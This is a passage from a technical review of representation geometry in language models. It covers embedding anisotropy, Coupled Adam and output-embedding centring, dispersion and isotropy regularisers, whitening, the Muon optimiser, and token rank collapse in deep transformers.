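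Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the early disadvantage of the large models to their bigger batches, which leave fewer optimiser steps for the same amount of data. As in the example, a shared divisor makes the steps of rare tokens smaller, so their embeddings may need more steps to reach useful positions. But the number of steps does not fully explain the results. After roughly 200,000 steps, Coupled Adam lowered the loss by 0.06 in the 125M model, 0.03 in the 760M model and only 0.001 in the 1.3B model. The benefit may shrink as models grow, though the change of design and data could also explain the difference.

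Cosine similarity between embeddings came to match human ratings of word similarity more closely. The correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.67 in the 2.6B model trained on 210 billion tokens, and from 0.05 to 0.57 in the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens.

Two further experiments tested what the improvement depends on. Training only the embeddings with plain gradient descent and momentum gave the 125M models an isotropy of 0.98 to 0.99, higher than with Coupled Adam, but loss was also higher at every data size. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk divided the shared second moment by 32, which makes the embedding steps almost six times larger, isotropy fell from 0.83 to 0.01 while the loss rose only from 2.97 to 2.98. The length of the mean embedding was still only 6% of the average embedding length. Isotropy fell mainly because the embeddings were longer, and the exponentials in $Z(c)$ magnify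 differences between long vectors.

None of these measurements gives the spectrum of the centred embeddings. The study reports that the ratio of the smallest to the largest singular value rose, but it computed the ratio without subtracting the mean, and a large mean vector inflates the largest singular value. Coupled Adam clearly reduces the shared offset, but it is an open question whether it also raises the effective rank.

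There is also some evidence against a shared divisor. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that a simplified Adam with one learning rate for the whole embedding matrix did slightly worse than ordinary Adam. Coupled Adam instead keeps a separate divisor for each coordinate, but the two results together suggest running a matched comparison before adopting it.

### Centring the output embeddings

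Another option is to leave Adam unchanged and remove the shift after each step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) does this to prevent a training failure in which the logits, the scores that enter the softmax, become extremely large. The logit of token $i$ is $e_i^Th$, so the average logit is $\mu^Th$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $\mu$ is the mean output embedding. A large mean that lines up with the hidden states therefore shifts all the logits together.

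In exact arithmetic, this shift would be harmless because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. But computers store large numbers less precisely, and the 16-bit format these models use can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256. Suppose one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have 128. The first token should get a probability of 14.2%, but if its logit rounds to 128, it gets 9.1%. Subtracting the mean first makes the logits about 0.45 and −0.05, which the format stores accurately enough to preserve the difference.

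Stollenwerk and colleagues propose two versions. The first, μ-centring, replaces every output embedding $e_i$ with $e_i - \mu$ after each optimiser step. The second, μ-loss, adds $\lambda\|\mu\|^2$ to the training loss, with a default $\lambda$ of 0.0001.

The experiments used models with 16 to 221 million parameters, trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. Small models at very high learning rates show instabilities that large models show at ordinary rates. Learning-rate sensitivity measures how far the loss exceeds the best loss, averaged over the seven rates. The table gives the results for the largest model, including three common alternatives. Z-loss penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, and soft-capping squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30.

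| Method | Separate input and output tables | Tied table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| Z-loss | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| μ-centring | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| μ-loss | 0.056 | 0.058 |

Both versions of centring beat z-loss and roughly matched soft-capping. Stollenwerk and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the smaller differences, since whether training diverges depends partly on chance. Centring added less than 1% to training time. μ-loss was also easy to tune, as any $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 100 kept training stable, whereas z-loss failed badly at 100.

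The experiments measure stability, not the finished model's quality on later tasks, and do not establish whether the advantage holds in models with billions of parameters. However, they show that a shared offset can cause practical harm even when no dimensions are lost.

The shared offset of the output embeddings does not affect the softmax's predictions in exact arithmetic, so removing it cannot by itself explain a lower loss with Coupled Adam. The gain more likely comes from the changed balance between update sizes for frequent and rare tokens, or from the tied table's use as input embeddings, where the softmax argument does not apply.

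### Earlier corrections

Gao and colleagues proposed the first remedy along with their diagnosis, a penalty on the average cosine similarity between token embeddings. Write $\hat e_i$ for an embedding rescaled to unit length. The sum of the cosines over all pairs of different tokens is

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\hat e_i^T\hat e_j = \Big\|\sum_i \hat e_i\Big\|^2 - V ,$$

so the penalty only shortens the mean of the rescaled embeddings. It is a close relative of μ-loss, although its authors intended it to widen the cone. Because it relies on average cosine, it would not prevent the earlier collapse onto $u$ and $-u$.

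Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a Laplacian penalty on the embeddings as an alternative. Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed spectrum control, which pushes the singular values of the output embedding matrix towards a slower decay. Of these penalties, it targets dimensional collapse most directly. Yu and colleagues (2022) observed that certain gradients of rare tokens cause the anisotropy, and weakened those gradients instead. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk regard this as consistent with their account, in which Adam greatly enlarges the steps of rare tokens.

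A different approach changes the embeddings only after training. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, describes the version by Mu and Viswanath (2018), called all-but-the-top. They found that trained word embeddings share a large mean and a few strong principal directions, which mostly encode how frequent a word is. Their method subtracts the mean $\mu$ and then removes the top $k$ principal directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$:

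$$e_i' = (e_i - \mu) - \sum_{r=1}^{k} u_r u_r^T(e_i - \mu) .$$

Only the second step, removing the top direction, changes the spectrum. It takes away one dimension but can still raise the effective rank, as it would from 2.0 to 2.8 in the earlier four-eigenvalue example. A higher effective rank after the removal is therefore not evidence that the embeddings contain more information.

Changing the training target can also reduce anisotropy. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues give part of the target probability to tokens that occur as the same parts of speech as the correct token (*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, 2024). The model then learns something about a rare verb whenever a common verb is correct. In a small eight-layer encoder trained on about 10 million words of text, this lowered both the average cosine similarity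 and the model's preference for sentences with common words. They measured cosine similarity between hidden states, so the result does not show how the token embeddings changed.

Subtracting the mean takes little compute and is a reasonable first step when searching a finished embedding table by cosine similarity. Removing a few top directions is also worth testing on labelled word pairs. If logits grow during pretraining, μ-centring addresses the cause and has no setting to tune. Coupled Adam makes most sense for long training runs when the token embeddings themselves will be used afterwards.

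### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

Adam's effect on the output layer explains a shift in token embeddings. Hidden states can also share a direction, and rare tokens may not be the cause. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens are responsible by studying models that read characters or bytes, some of which have no rare vocabulary items. They averaged the cosine similarity between randomly chosen hidden states in each layer. Every model that read characters or bytes had a high average in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes tended to have the highest.

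Transformers trained on other kinds of data gave similar results. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the vision transformers also had high values in some layers, but MiT had almost none and ViT had low values throughout. Most convolutional image networks were close to isotropic.

Godey and colleagues then tested whether a shared offset explains these cosines. If it does, they reasoned, layers with a longer mean vector should have a higher average cosine. They found no significant correlation in several models, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT, and concluded that an offset is not always responsible. This test is weak because the length of the mean is hard to interpret without dividing it by the typical length of the vectors, which changes from layer to layer. The identity for the cosine penalty shows that whenever many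 vectors have a high average cosine, their rescaled versions have a long mean.

Godey and colleagues propose attention as the cause. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first attends to the second. When they added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. They also found that as a BERT model trained, the average query and average key of most attention heads came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention grew sharper.

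Splitting each query and key into its average and a remainder, $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$, gives

$$q_i^Tk_j = \bar q^T\bar k + \tilde q_i^T\bar k + \bar q^T\tilde k_j + \tilde q_i^T\tilde k_j .$$

The first two terms are the same for every token $j$ that token $i$ can attend to, so the softmax cancels them. The alignment of the two averages, which makes the first term large, therefore cannot sharpen attention directly. A shared query direction can sharpen it through the third term, which favours the same keys for every query. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), they said only that anisotropy might be inherent.

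In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reply with a counterexample, finding that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. Papers in this field use "embedding space" for both token embeddings and hidden states. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to Pythia's lack of weight tying. This fits the Adam-based account, in which the shift arises in the output table and reaches the input table only if the two tables are the same.

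Measurements of input token embeddings in recent models support the same conclusion. Shravan reports average cosines of 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, which have separate input and output embedding tables, and of 0.06, 0.13 and 0.45 for small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 families, which use one table for both. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shravan also calls GPT-OSS-120B by far the most anisotropic, because its mean embedding has a length of 22, compared with 0.35 or less in four of the others. But its average cosine is only 0.05, so its individual embeddings must also be long, and the shared direction is a small part of them.

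Bernas and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for both kinds of vector. They tracked how far each token's embedding moved around its average position after early training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed in a smaller region than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In the multilingual EuroBERT models, the relationship was weak or absent.

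Their theory assumes that, near any point, the vectors lie close to a curved, low-dimensional surface. A small displacement of size $t$ along this surface moves a vector away from the tangent plane by about $t^2$. On the curve $y = x^2/2$, for example, moving 0.1 along the tangent changes the height by 0.005, 20 times less. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so the weight updates are much larger along the tangent directions. Training then strengthens those directions further, and the vectors become more concentrated.

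To test this, Bernas and colleagues compared gradients in ten models along the leading principal directions of the hidden states from early in training and along an equal number of other directions. The leading directions often received at least ten times as much squared gradient per dimension. This ratio usually fell later in training. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, it dropped from 20.6 to 1.6.

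A large ratio does not confirm the theory's claim about curvature. Even if the errors from later layers were random, the squared gradient along a direction would grow with the variance of the inputs along that direction, and leading principal directions have high variance by definition. The measurements support a simpler mechanism, in which training tends to reinforce directions that are already strong.

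The exceptions show that transformers need not be anisotropic. The character and speech models make it unlikely that rare tokens are the only cause of anisotropy in hidden states. Centring the output embedding table would not remove an offset that arises inside the attention layers, so anyone who finds a high average cosine should measure the token embeddings and each layer's hidden states separately before choosing a correction.

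## Regularising the hidden states of language models

A loss term can act directly on the hidden states, either spreading them out or concentrating them. Both approaches have produced small gains. These results are mostly compatible because they involve different models, stages of training and measures. The choice of measure matters because lowering the cosine similarity of hidden states leaves their covariance spectrum almost unchanged.

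### Condensation in small models

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of tokens in a text at each layer. In small models such as GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, the average similarity rose with depth, and in GPT-2's deep layers almost every pair had a cosine near 1. They call this embedding condensation. In larger models of the same families, the average stayed moderate or declined after an initial rise.

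To isolate the effect of size, a further experiment compared four GPT-2-style models, each trained on 1 billion tokens, that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers. The hidden states of the larger models again condensed less. Hidden states had the same number of dimensions in all four models, so a higher-dimensional space cannot explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. In checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, condensation was strongest at initialisation and training gradually reversed it, so larger models may reverse it faster or more completely. The four small models trained for only about 1,900 steps, too few to tell which. Qwen2.5 models distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1 condensed about as much as ordinary Qwen2.5 models.

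GPT-2's condensation probably reflects a direction that all text shares rather than tokens merging within each text, as Ethayarajh's comparison of words within and across sentences suggests.

### The dispersion loss

Liu and colleagues add a term that pushes the tokens of a text apart in angle. With $z_i$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at one layer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \log\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\Big(-\frac{\arccos(\cos(z_i,z_j))}{\pi\tau}\Big) .$$

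The arccosine turns each cosine into an angle, and dividing by $\pi$ puts it between 0 and 1. With the default temperature $\tau = 1$, a parallel pair contributes 1 to the sum and a perpendicular pair about 0.61. The training program combines the term across all layers and adds it to the next-token loss with a weight of 0.1.

The term depends strongly on any offset the vectors share and only weakly on the number of directions they use. The table shows its value for four arrangements of many vectors. These values use the sum divided by the number of pairs, which shifts the loss by a constant.

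| Arrangement | Effective rank after centring | Dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors parallel and equally long | None (no variance) | 0 |
| Even spread in 1,000 dimensions plus a shared offset, average cosine 0.9 | 1,000 | −0.14 |
| Even spread around a circle | 2 | −0.46 |
| Even spread in 1,000 dimensions, no offset | 1,000 | −0.50 |

Representations arranged in a circle get more than 90% of the possible reward while using only two dimensions. Liu and colleagues measured cosines rather than the covariance spectrum, so their results do not establish whether the effective rank rises.

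### How large the gains are

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues continued training four pretrained models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average score on ten language benchmarks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | With dispersion loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 ± 0.11 | 35.61 ± 0.12 | 0.66 |
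| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 ± 0.18 | 39.35 ± 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 ± 0.37 | 47.45 ± 0.16 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 ± 0.17 | 55.68 ± 0.21 | 1.11 |

The gains are four to six times the standard deviation, so differences between seeds are unlikely to explain them. The gain for GPT-2 is probably overstated, though. Liu and colleagues tried seven combinations of weight and temperature on that model and chose the one that scored best on the same ten benchmarks. The other six gained 0.32 to 0.47 points. More than a third of the 0.66-point gain also comes from one benchmark of medical exam questions, on which both versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

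A decorrelation penalty, which acts on the covariance matrix much as VICReg's does, improved results by 0.3 to 0.7 points. For GPT-2, the dispersion loss was not significantly better than this penalty or than periodically resetting the token embeddings. For the other three models, the dispersion loss beat the best alternative by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

Spreading the hidden states in the later half of GPT-2's layers helped more than spreading those in the earlier half, which fits the observation that condensation increases with depth. Spreading only the later half averaged 35.37, below the 35.61 for all layers.

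Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. The loss raised the average of the ten benchmark scores from 34.84 to 36.01, but they don't report how much the scores vary between runs. Almost two thirds of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and four of the ten scores fell. Most scores are multiples of half a point, so each task probably had about 200 questions. That would give each score a standard error of about 3 points, making this result much weaker evidence than the repeated runs.

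*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for spreading hidden states apart during next-token training. It found that models with a larger average cosine distance between hidden states tend to predict text better, and that adding a training term that pushes these states apart improved prediction.

### I-STAR and the case for concentration

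Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found gains in the opposite direction. Their method, I-STAR, uses a version of IsoScore that a training program can differentiate. The published algorithm rescales the covariance eigenvalues, measures their distance from equality and rescales the result, but these steps simplify to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1} ,$$

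where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For the earlier four-eigenvalue example, with a participation ratio of 1.53, the score is 0.18. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}) ,$$

so a positive $\lambda$ spreads the variance and a negative one concentrates it. The program computes the score on tokens from all layers together.

A training batch has too few tokens for a reliable estimate. Rudman and Eickhoff give the example of a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a true score of 0.86. By the sampling formula given earlier, 700 tokens would yield only about 0.44. They therefore mix the batch covariance with one from a much larger sample,

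$$\Sigma = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_{\text{batch}} + \zeta\,\Sigma_{\text{sample}} ,$$

and recompute the second matrix after every epoch. Without this correction, performance fell by up to about 6%.

"Stable Anisotropic Regularization" tested I-STAR by fine-tuning three small text encoders, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks, including sentiment classification and question answering, with five seeds each. With a negative $\lambda$, which lowers IsoScore, the average score rose in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Eleven of these gains exceeded the standard deviation between seeds, and the largest was 1.2 points. I-STAR had two more settings to tune than the baseline, which favours it slightly. Across settings, raising IsoScore generally lowered performance, which also supports the conclusion that lowering it helps.

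*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that a strictly even spread of hidden states rules out clusters, which classification training tends to produce. With two classes, for example, cross-entropy keeps pushing the groups apart along one direction, raising the variance only in that direction. A penalty on uneven variance opposes this separation.

### A later test of both penalties

In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) tested I-STAR in a different setting. They had found that languages with little web text have more similar hidden states in the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text in a language and the average cosine similarity of its hidden states was −0.95 across 30 languages.

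They then continued the pretraining of nine decoder models of 1 to 12 billion parameters separately on each of ten African languages. They added either I-STAR with a positive weight or the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues, applied to the last layer's hidden states. Negative weights for I-STAR gave no benefit in their tuning runs. The table shows average scores on tests of inference, knowledge and mathematics for the five larger models.

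| Model | Ordinary continued pretraining | With cosine penalty | With I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.9% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 36.2% |

In the four smaller models, neither penalty changed the average by more than 0.2 points. Differences this small could easily be chance.

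Both penalties changed the geometry as intended. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.20 and IsoScore by 0.003. I-STAR lowered the cosine by 0.05 and raised IsoScore by 0.027. With 4,096 coordinates, that IsoScore increase corresponds to a rise of about 110 in the participation ratio, so the model used many more directions, but it did no better on the tests.

### Spreading, concentrating or neither

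The results for the dispersion loss and I-STAR can both hold. The dispersion loss widens the angles between tokens in decoders that are still learning to predict text. I-STAR with a negative weight lowers the participation ratio in encoders during fine-tuning on labelled tasks. Both changes could even occur in the same model, if its token vectors lost their shared offset while their remaining variance became concentrated in fewer directions.

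In Rudman and Eickhoff's fine-tuning runs, the cosine penalty lowered the score in 20 of 27 combinations, twice by about 5 points, but in continued pretraining it was mostly harmless. The stage of training may explain the difference. Fine-tuning a sentiment classifier involves gathering texts into a few groups within a few epochs, while next-token prediction requires keeping thousands of possible continuations apart. Applying the same penalty to one model at both stages would test this explanation.

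For most models, leaving the hidden states unregularised is a reasonable default. The dispersion loss is worth trying on a small decoder that is still in training, as it added only 3% to 5% to training time. Concentration is worth testing when fine-tuning an encoder for classification, using held-out data to choose its weight.

A concentrated spectrum is not by itself a sign of ability. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning et al., 2025) compared 18 language models using $-\tfrac12\ln\det C$ as a measure of compression, where $C$ is the covariance matrix. Tiny eigenvalues dominate this measure. Dividing any eigenvalue by 1,000 raises the measure by about 3.5, even if that direction held almost no variance. The measure's rank correlation with the models' measured ability was 0.45, compared with 0.92 for a measure that weights each logarithm by its eigenvalue.

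### Models that output one vector per text

Search and clustering tools need a single vector for a whole text. In *Learning to Compress*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama-2 to produce one by training it to compress text. The encoder reads a passage followed by eight extra tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model must predict the rest of the text from the hidden states of those eight tokens alone. The average of these hidden states is the text's vector.

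Let $c$ be the passage, $m$ the eight hidden states and $y_{<j}$ the continuation before word $j$. The likelihood loss is

$$-\log p(y_j \mid m, y_{<j}) ,$$

and the KL-divergence loss is

$$\sum_v p(v \mid c, y_{<j})\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c, y_{<j})}{p(v \mid m, y_{<j})} ,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The likelihood loss uses only the word that actually came next. The KL loss compares the probabilities of all words with those that the frozen model gives when it sees the full passage.

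Zhang and colleagues trained each version on 32,000 texts and computed the covariance spectrum on 60,000 others. The likelihood version used on the order of 10 of its 4,096 dimensions, and the KL version on the order of 100. They suggest that the KL loss preserves more information about infrequent tokens.

The KL loss also has a less noisy target. If the original model considers two continuations equally likely, the likelihood loss favours whichever one appeared in the text, while the KL loss assigns each a probability of one half every time. More data should therefore help the likelihood version, and in one poor run, four times as much data raised its score from 42.95 to 48.38.

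Contrastive training followed, first on unlabelled sentences and then on labelled pairs. The table gives average scores on 14 tasks after each stage and includes a third version, which reconstructed the passage itself.

| Compression objective | After compression | After unlabelled contrastive training | After labelled contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the passage | 35.8 | 45.4 | 65.5 |
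| Continue it, likelihood loss | 46.2 | 56.8 | 65.9 |
| Continue it, KL loss | 52.5 | 58.5 | 66.8 |

After compression, the KL version led the likelihood version by 6.3 points, which is not much larger than the likelihood version's standard deviation of 5.3 across five runs. The KL version varied far less, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Its lead had shrunk to 0.9 points by the end, so the choice of compression loss matters most when no labelled pairs are available. The KL version's number of effective dimensions rose at each contrastive stage, whereas the BERT-based sentence encoders discussed earlier improved as their rank fell.

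### Whitening finished sentence vectors

Whitening, described earlier for self-supervised embeddings, can also be applied to sentence vectors from a trained model, and it takes much less compute than retraining. It can greatly change the cosine similarity between two sentences. For example, if their centred vectors are (4, 1) and (4, −1), their cosine is 15/17, or 0.88. If the standard deviations along the two directions are 4 and 1, dividing by them gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the second direction carries meaning or noise.

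The results depend on the model and the task. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) tested several ways of processing vectors after training. For each model, the methods that scored best on sentence similarity and clustering also gave a higher IsoScore than plain averaging. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening raised the IsoScore of LLaMA2's vectors from near 0 to almost 1, but that higher isotropy did not necessarily improve performance. On sentence similarity, whitening did not generally help models already fine-tuned for sentence vectors.

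Classification has less to gain from whitening, because a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights can learn the same rescaling. For similarity search with an untuned model, whitening is worth testing on a few hundred labelled pairs. Dropping the lowest-variance directions before whitening avoids amplifying their noise.

Regularisation during training can also even out the spectrum of text vectors. *REZE* (2026) reports that its regulariser raised IsoScore more than threefold on financial and code benchmarks and more than twofold on chemistry, compared with standard training. The whitening results show that such an increase does not guarantee better task performance.

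### Predicting representations and words together

A language model can also learn to predict hidden states, as a JEPA does, while it learns to predict words. Boukhari trained a small encoder on Wikipedia with the loss

$$\lambda\big(1 - \cos(\hat h, h)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} ,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state that a slowly averaged teacher gives for a masked span, $\hat h$ is the encoder's prediction of it, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$ is the loss for guessing masked words. As in ordinary language models, the word loss guards against a constant output.

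The weight $\lambda$ is learned, which could weaken that safeguard. Gradient descent on $\lambda$ lowers the total loss by shifting weight towards whichever loss is smaller. The cosine loss is at most 2, while the word loss is usually larger early in training, so $\lambda$ drifts towards giving the word loss no weight. $\lambda$ changed slowly in Boukhari's short runs, but a fixed weight would be safer in longer ones.

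The joint encoder's sentence vectors were slightly less alike than those of an encoder trained only on masked words. On film-review sentences, the reported spread corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.96 with the joint loss and 0.99 without it. With max pooling, the joint encoder's RankMe was 4% to 11% higher on four of five datasets and slightly lower on the fifth. The joint encoder did slightly worse on three labelled tasks and better on one, paraphrase detection. These differences are too small to show that the added prediction task improves a text encoder. Adding SIGReg could spread the vectors further, but spread alone does not guarantee that they contain useful information.

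### Muon and the rank of hidden states

The optimiser can change the spectrum without any extra loss term. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, transforms the averaged gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. If this gradient has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^T$, Muon updates the weights along $UV^T$, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. The weights then move as far in a direction whose singular value was 0.1 as in one whose singular value was 10. Coupled Adam, by contrast, changes only the updates of the token embeddings.

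Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, measured the effect on hidden states. They trained GPT-2-style models and small vision transformers with each optimiser, using the same data and training budget but separately tuned learning rates. The table gives the effective rank averaged over 12 layers. The formula uses the squared singular values of the hidden-state matrix and does not subtract the mean, so an offset shared by the hidden states may lower all the values.

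| Optimiser | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.12 | 1.86 |
| SGD | Not tested | 3.39 |
| Muon | 16.00 | 6.88 |

The language models trained with Muon also predicted text better after fine-tuning on three instruction datasets, even though Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned every model with Adam. They prove that Muon reaches a higher effective rank than Adam at the same training loss in a simplified one-layer classifier.

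The higher rank may not explain why Muon's features transfer better. In the vision transformer, plain gradient descent (SGD) produced a higher effective rank than Adam, but SGD's features transferred less well to new image tasks.

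## Keeping tokens distinct in deep transformers

A language model's hidden states can be well spread across texts even when those of the tokens within one text are hard to distinguish. This happens in token rank collapse, where repeated attention steps average the tokens' hidden states until they are nearly parallel or identical. Skip connections are the main protection, and normalisation and smaller layer outputs can help. In a 2026 experiment on small collapsed models, restoring the skip connections brought the rank back, but adding a loss term did not.

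### How averaging removes differences

Take a text of two tokens with hidden states $a$ and $b$. Suppose that each attention step gives a token's own vector a weight of 0.7 and the other vector a weight of 0.3. The new difference between them is

$$(0.7a + 0.3b) - (0.3a + 0.7b) = 0.4\,(a - b) ,$$

while their mean stays the same. After five layers, $0.4^5$, or about 1%, of the difference remains.

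With a skip connection, the difference grows by a factor of $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ per layer and the mean by a factor of $1 + 1 = 2$, so the ratio of the difference to the mean is multiplied by 0.7 at each layer. About 17% of the original ratio remains after five layers, and less than 0.1% after twenty. This ratio matters because transformers repeatedly rescale each vector to a standard length. In this example, the skip connection only slows the collapse, although a trained network's other weights can counteract the collapse.

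### The theorem for pure attention

The example keeps the attention weights fixed, but real attention computes them from the tokens, which can make the collapse much faster. Let $R$ contain the differences between the tokens and a common vector. If $R$ were zero, every token would have the same attention pattern and receive the same output. When $R$ is small, the differences between the tokens' attention patterns are proportional to $R^2$. These are multiplied by the differences between the tokens themselves, so the differences that remain after one layer are proportional to $R^3$.

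For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\|R_L\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{(3^L-1)/2}\|R_0\|^{3^L} ,$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weight matrices and $d_{qk}$ is the number of coordinates in each query and key. If the bracket equals 1 and the initial differences have size 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three.

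The theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other and that the network has no skip connections or feed-forward layers. Its bound guarantees convergence only if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough. Feed-forward layers can slow the convergence by enlarging these differences.

Dong and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 text excerpts of 128 tokens each. Without skip connections, the tokens converged rapidly in all three models, before and after training. Keeping the feed-forward layers did not seem to help, but removing the skip connections had given those layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

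Skip connections let information bypass any layer. In a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads per layer, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ routes pass through exactly $l$ attention steps. In small models trained on three simple tasks, most of the performance came from the short routes. On a memorisation task with two possible labels, routes through a single attention step reached over 80% accuracy, while long routes did little better than guessing.

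### Vanishing gradients and residual scaling

Collapse also stops the network from learning where to attend. If all tokens have the same vector, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights cannot lower the loss. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gradients of the query and key weights then vanish. The proof assumes uniform attention, which a newly initialized network approximately has.

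For Gaussian tokens with correlation $\rho$, the typical size of the query gradient is proportional to $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 1% of its value for uncorrelated tokens. The gradient of the value weights, which determine what each token passes on, grows as the correlation rises, becoming about 11 times as large in a text of 128 tokens.

Noci and colleagues also show that ordinary skip connections are not enough to keep tokens distinct as depth grows without limit. With uniform attention, each attention step adds the same vector to every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same while the shared part grows. Multiplying the attention output by $\alpha$ before adding it makes the expected squared length of the shared part grow by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ per layer. The remedy is to set $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, which keeps the total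 growth factor, $(1+1/L)^L$, below 2.72.

Suppose the shared part initially accounts for 10% of the tokens' squared length. After 12 layers, it accounts for 99.8% with $\alpha = 1$ and 23% with the scaled version. This calculation leaves out nonlinear layers and describes only the start of training.

On German-to-English translation, a transformer trained with plain gradient descent scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Scaling the layer outputs and removing normalisation raised the score to 32.8. Also multiplying the attention scores by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients, raised it to 35.7. Most of the gain therefore came from the larger gradients. A standard model trained with Adam scored 35.4.

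### Masks and layer normalisation

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that pure attention still collapses exponentially with such a mask. This happens whenever one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. A local mask slows the collapse by lengthening these routes. If tokens attend only to their immediate neighbours, the middle token of a 128-token text needs about 64 layers to influence both ends. But the model then also needs more layers to combine useful information from distant tokens.

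Layer normalisation can prevent the collapse as well as slow it. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role, but their argument assumed that it rescales coordinates, whereas it rescales each token separately. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample with two tokens. The first token is at (0, 1) and attends only to itself, while the second attends equally to both. The value matrix maps $(x, y)$ to $(x, 2x+y)$, which leaves the first token unchanged.

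If the second token is at (−0.5, −0.87), averaging moves it to (−0.25, 0.07), and the value matrix then moves it to (−0.25, −0.43), which has the original direction but half the length. Normalisation restores the length, so the two tokens stay apart at any depth. Without normalisation, the second token would gradually move to (0, 1) as well.

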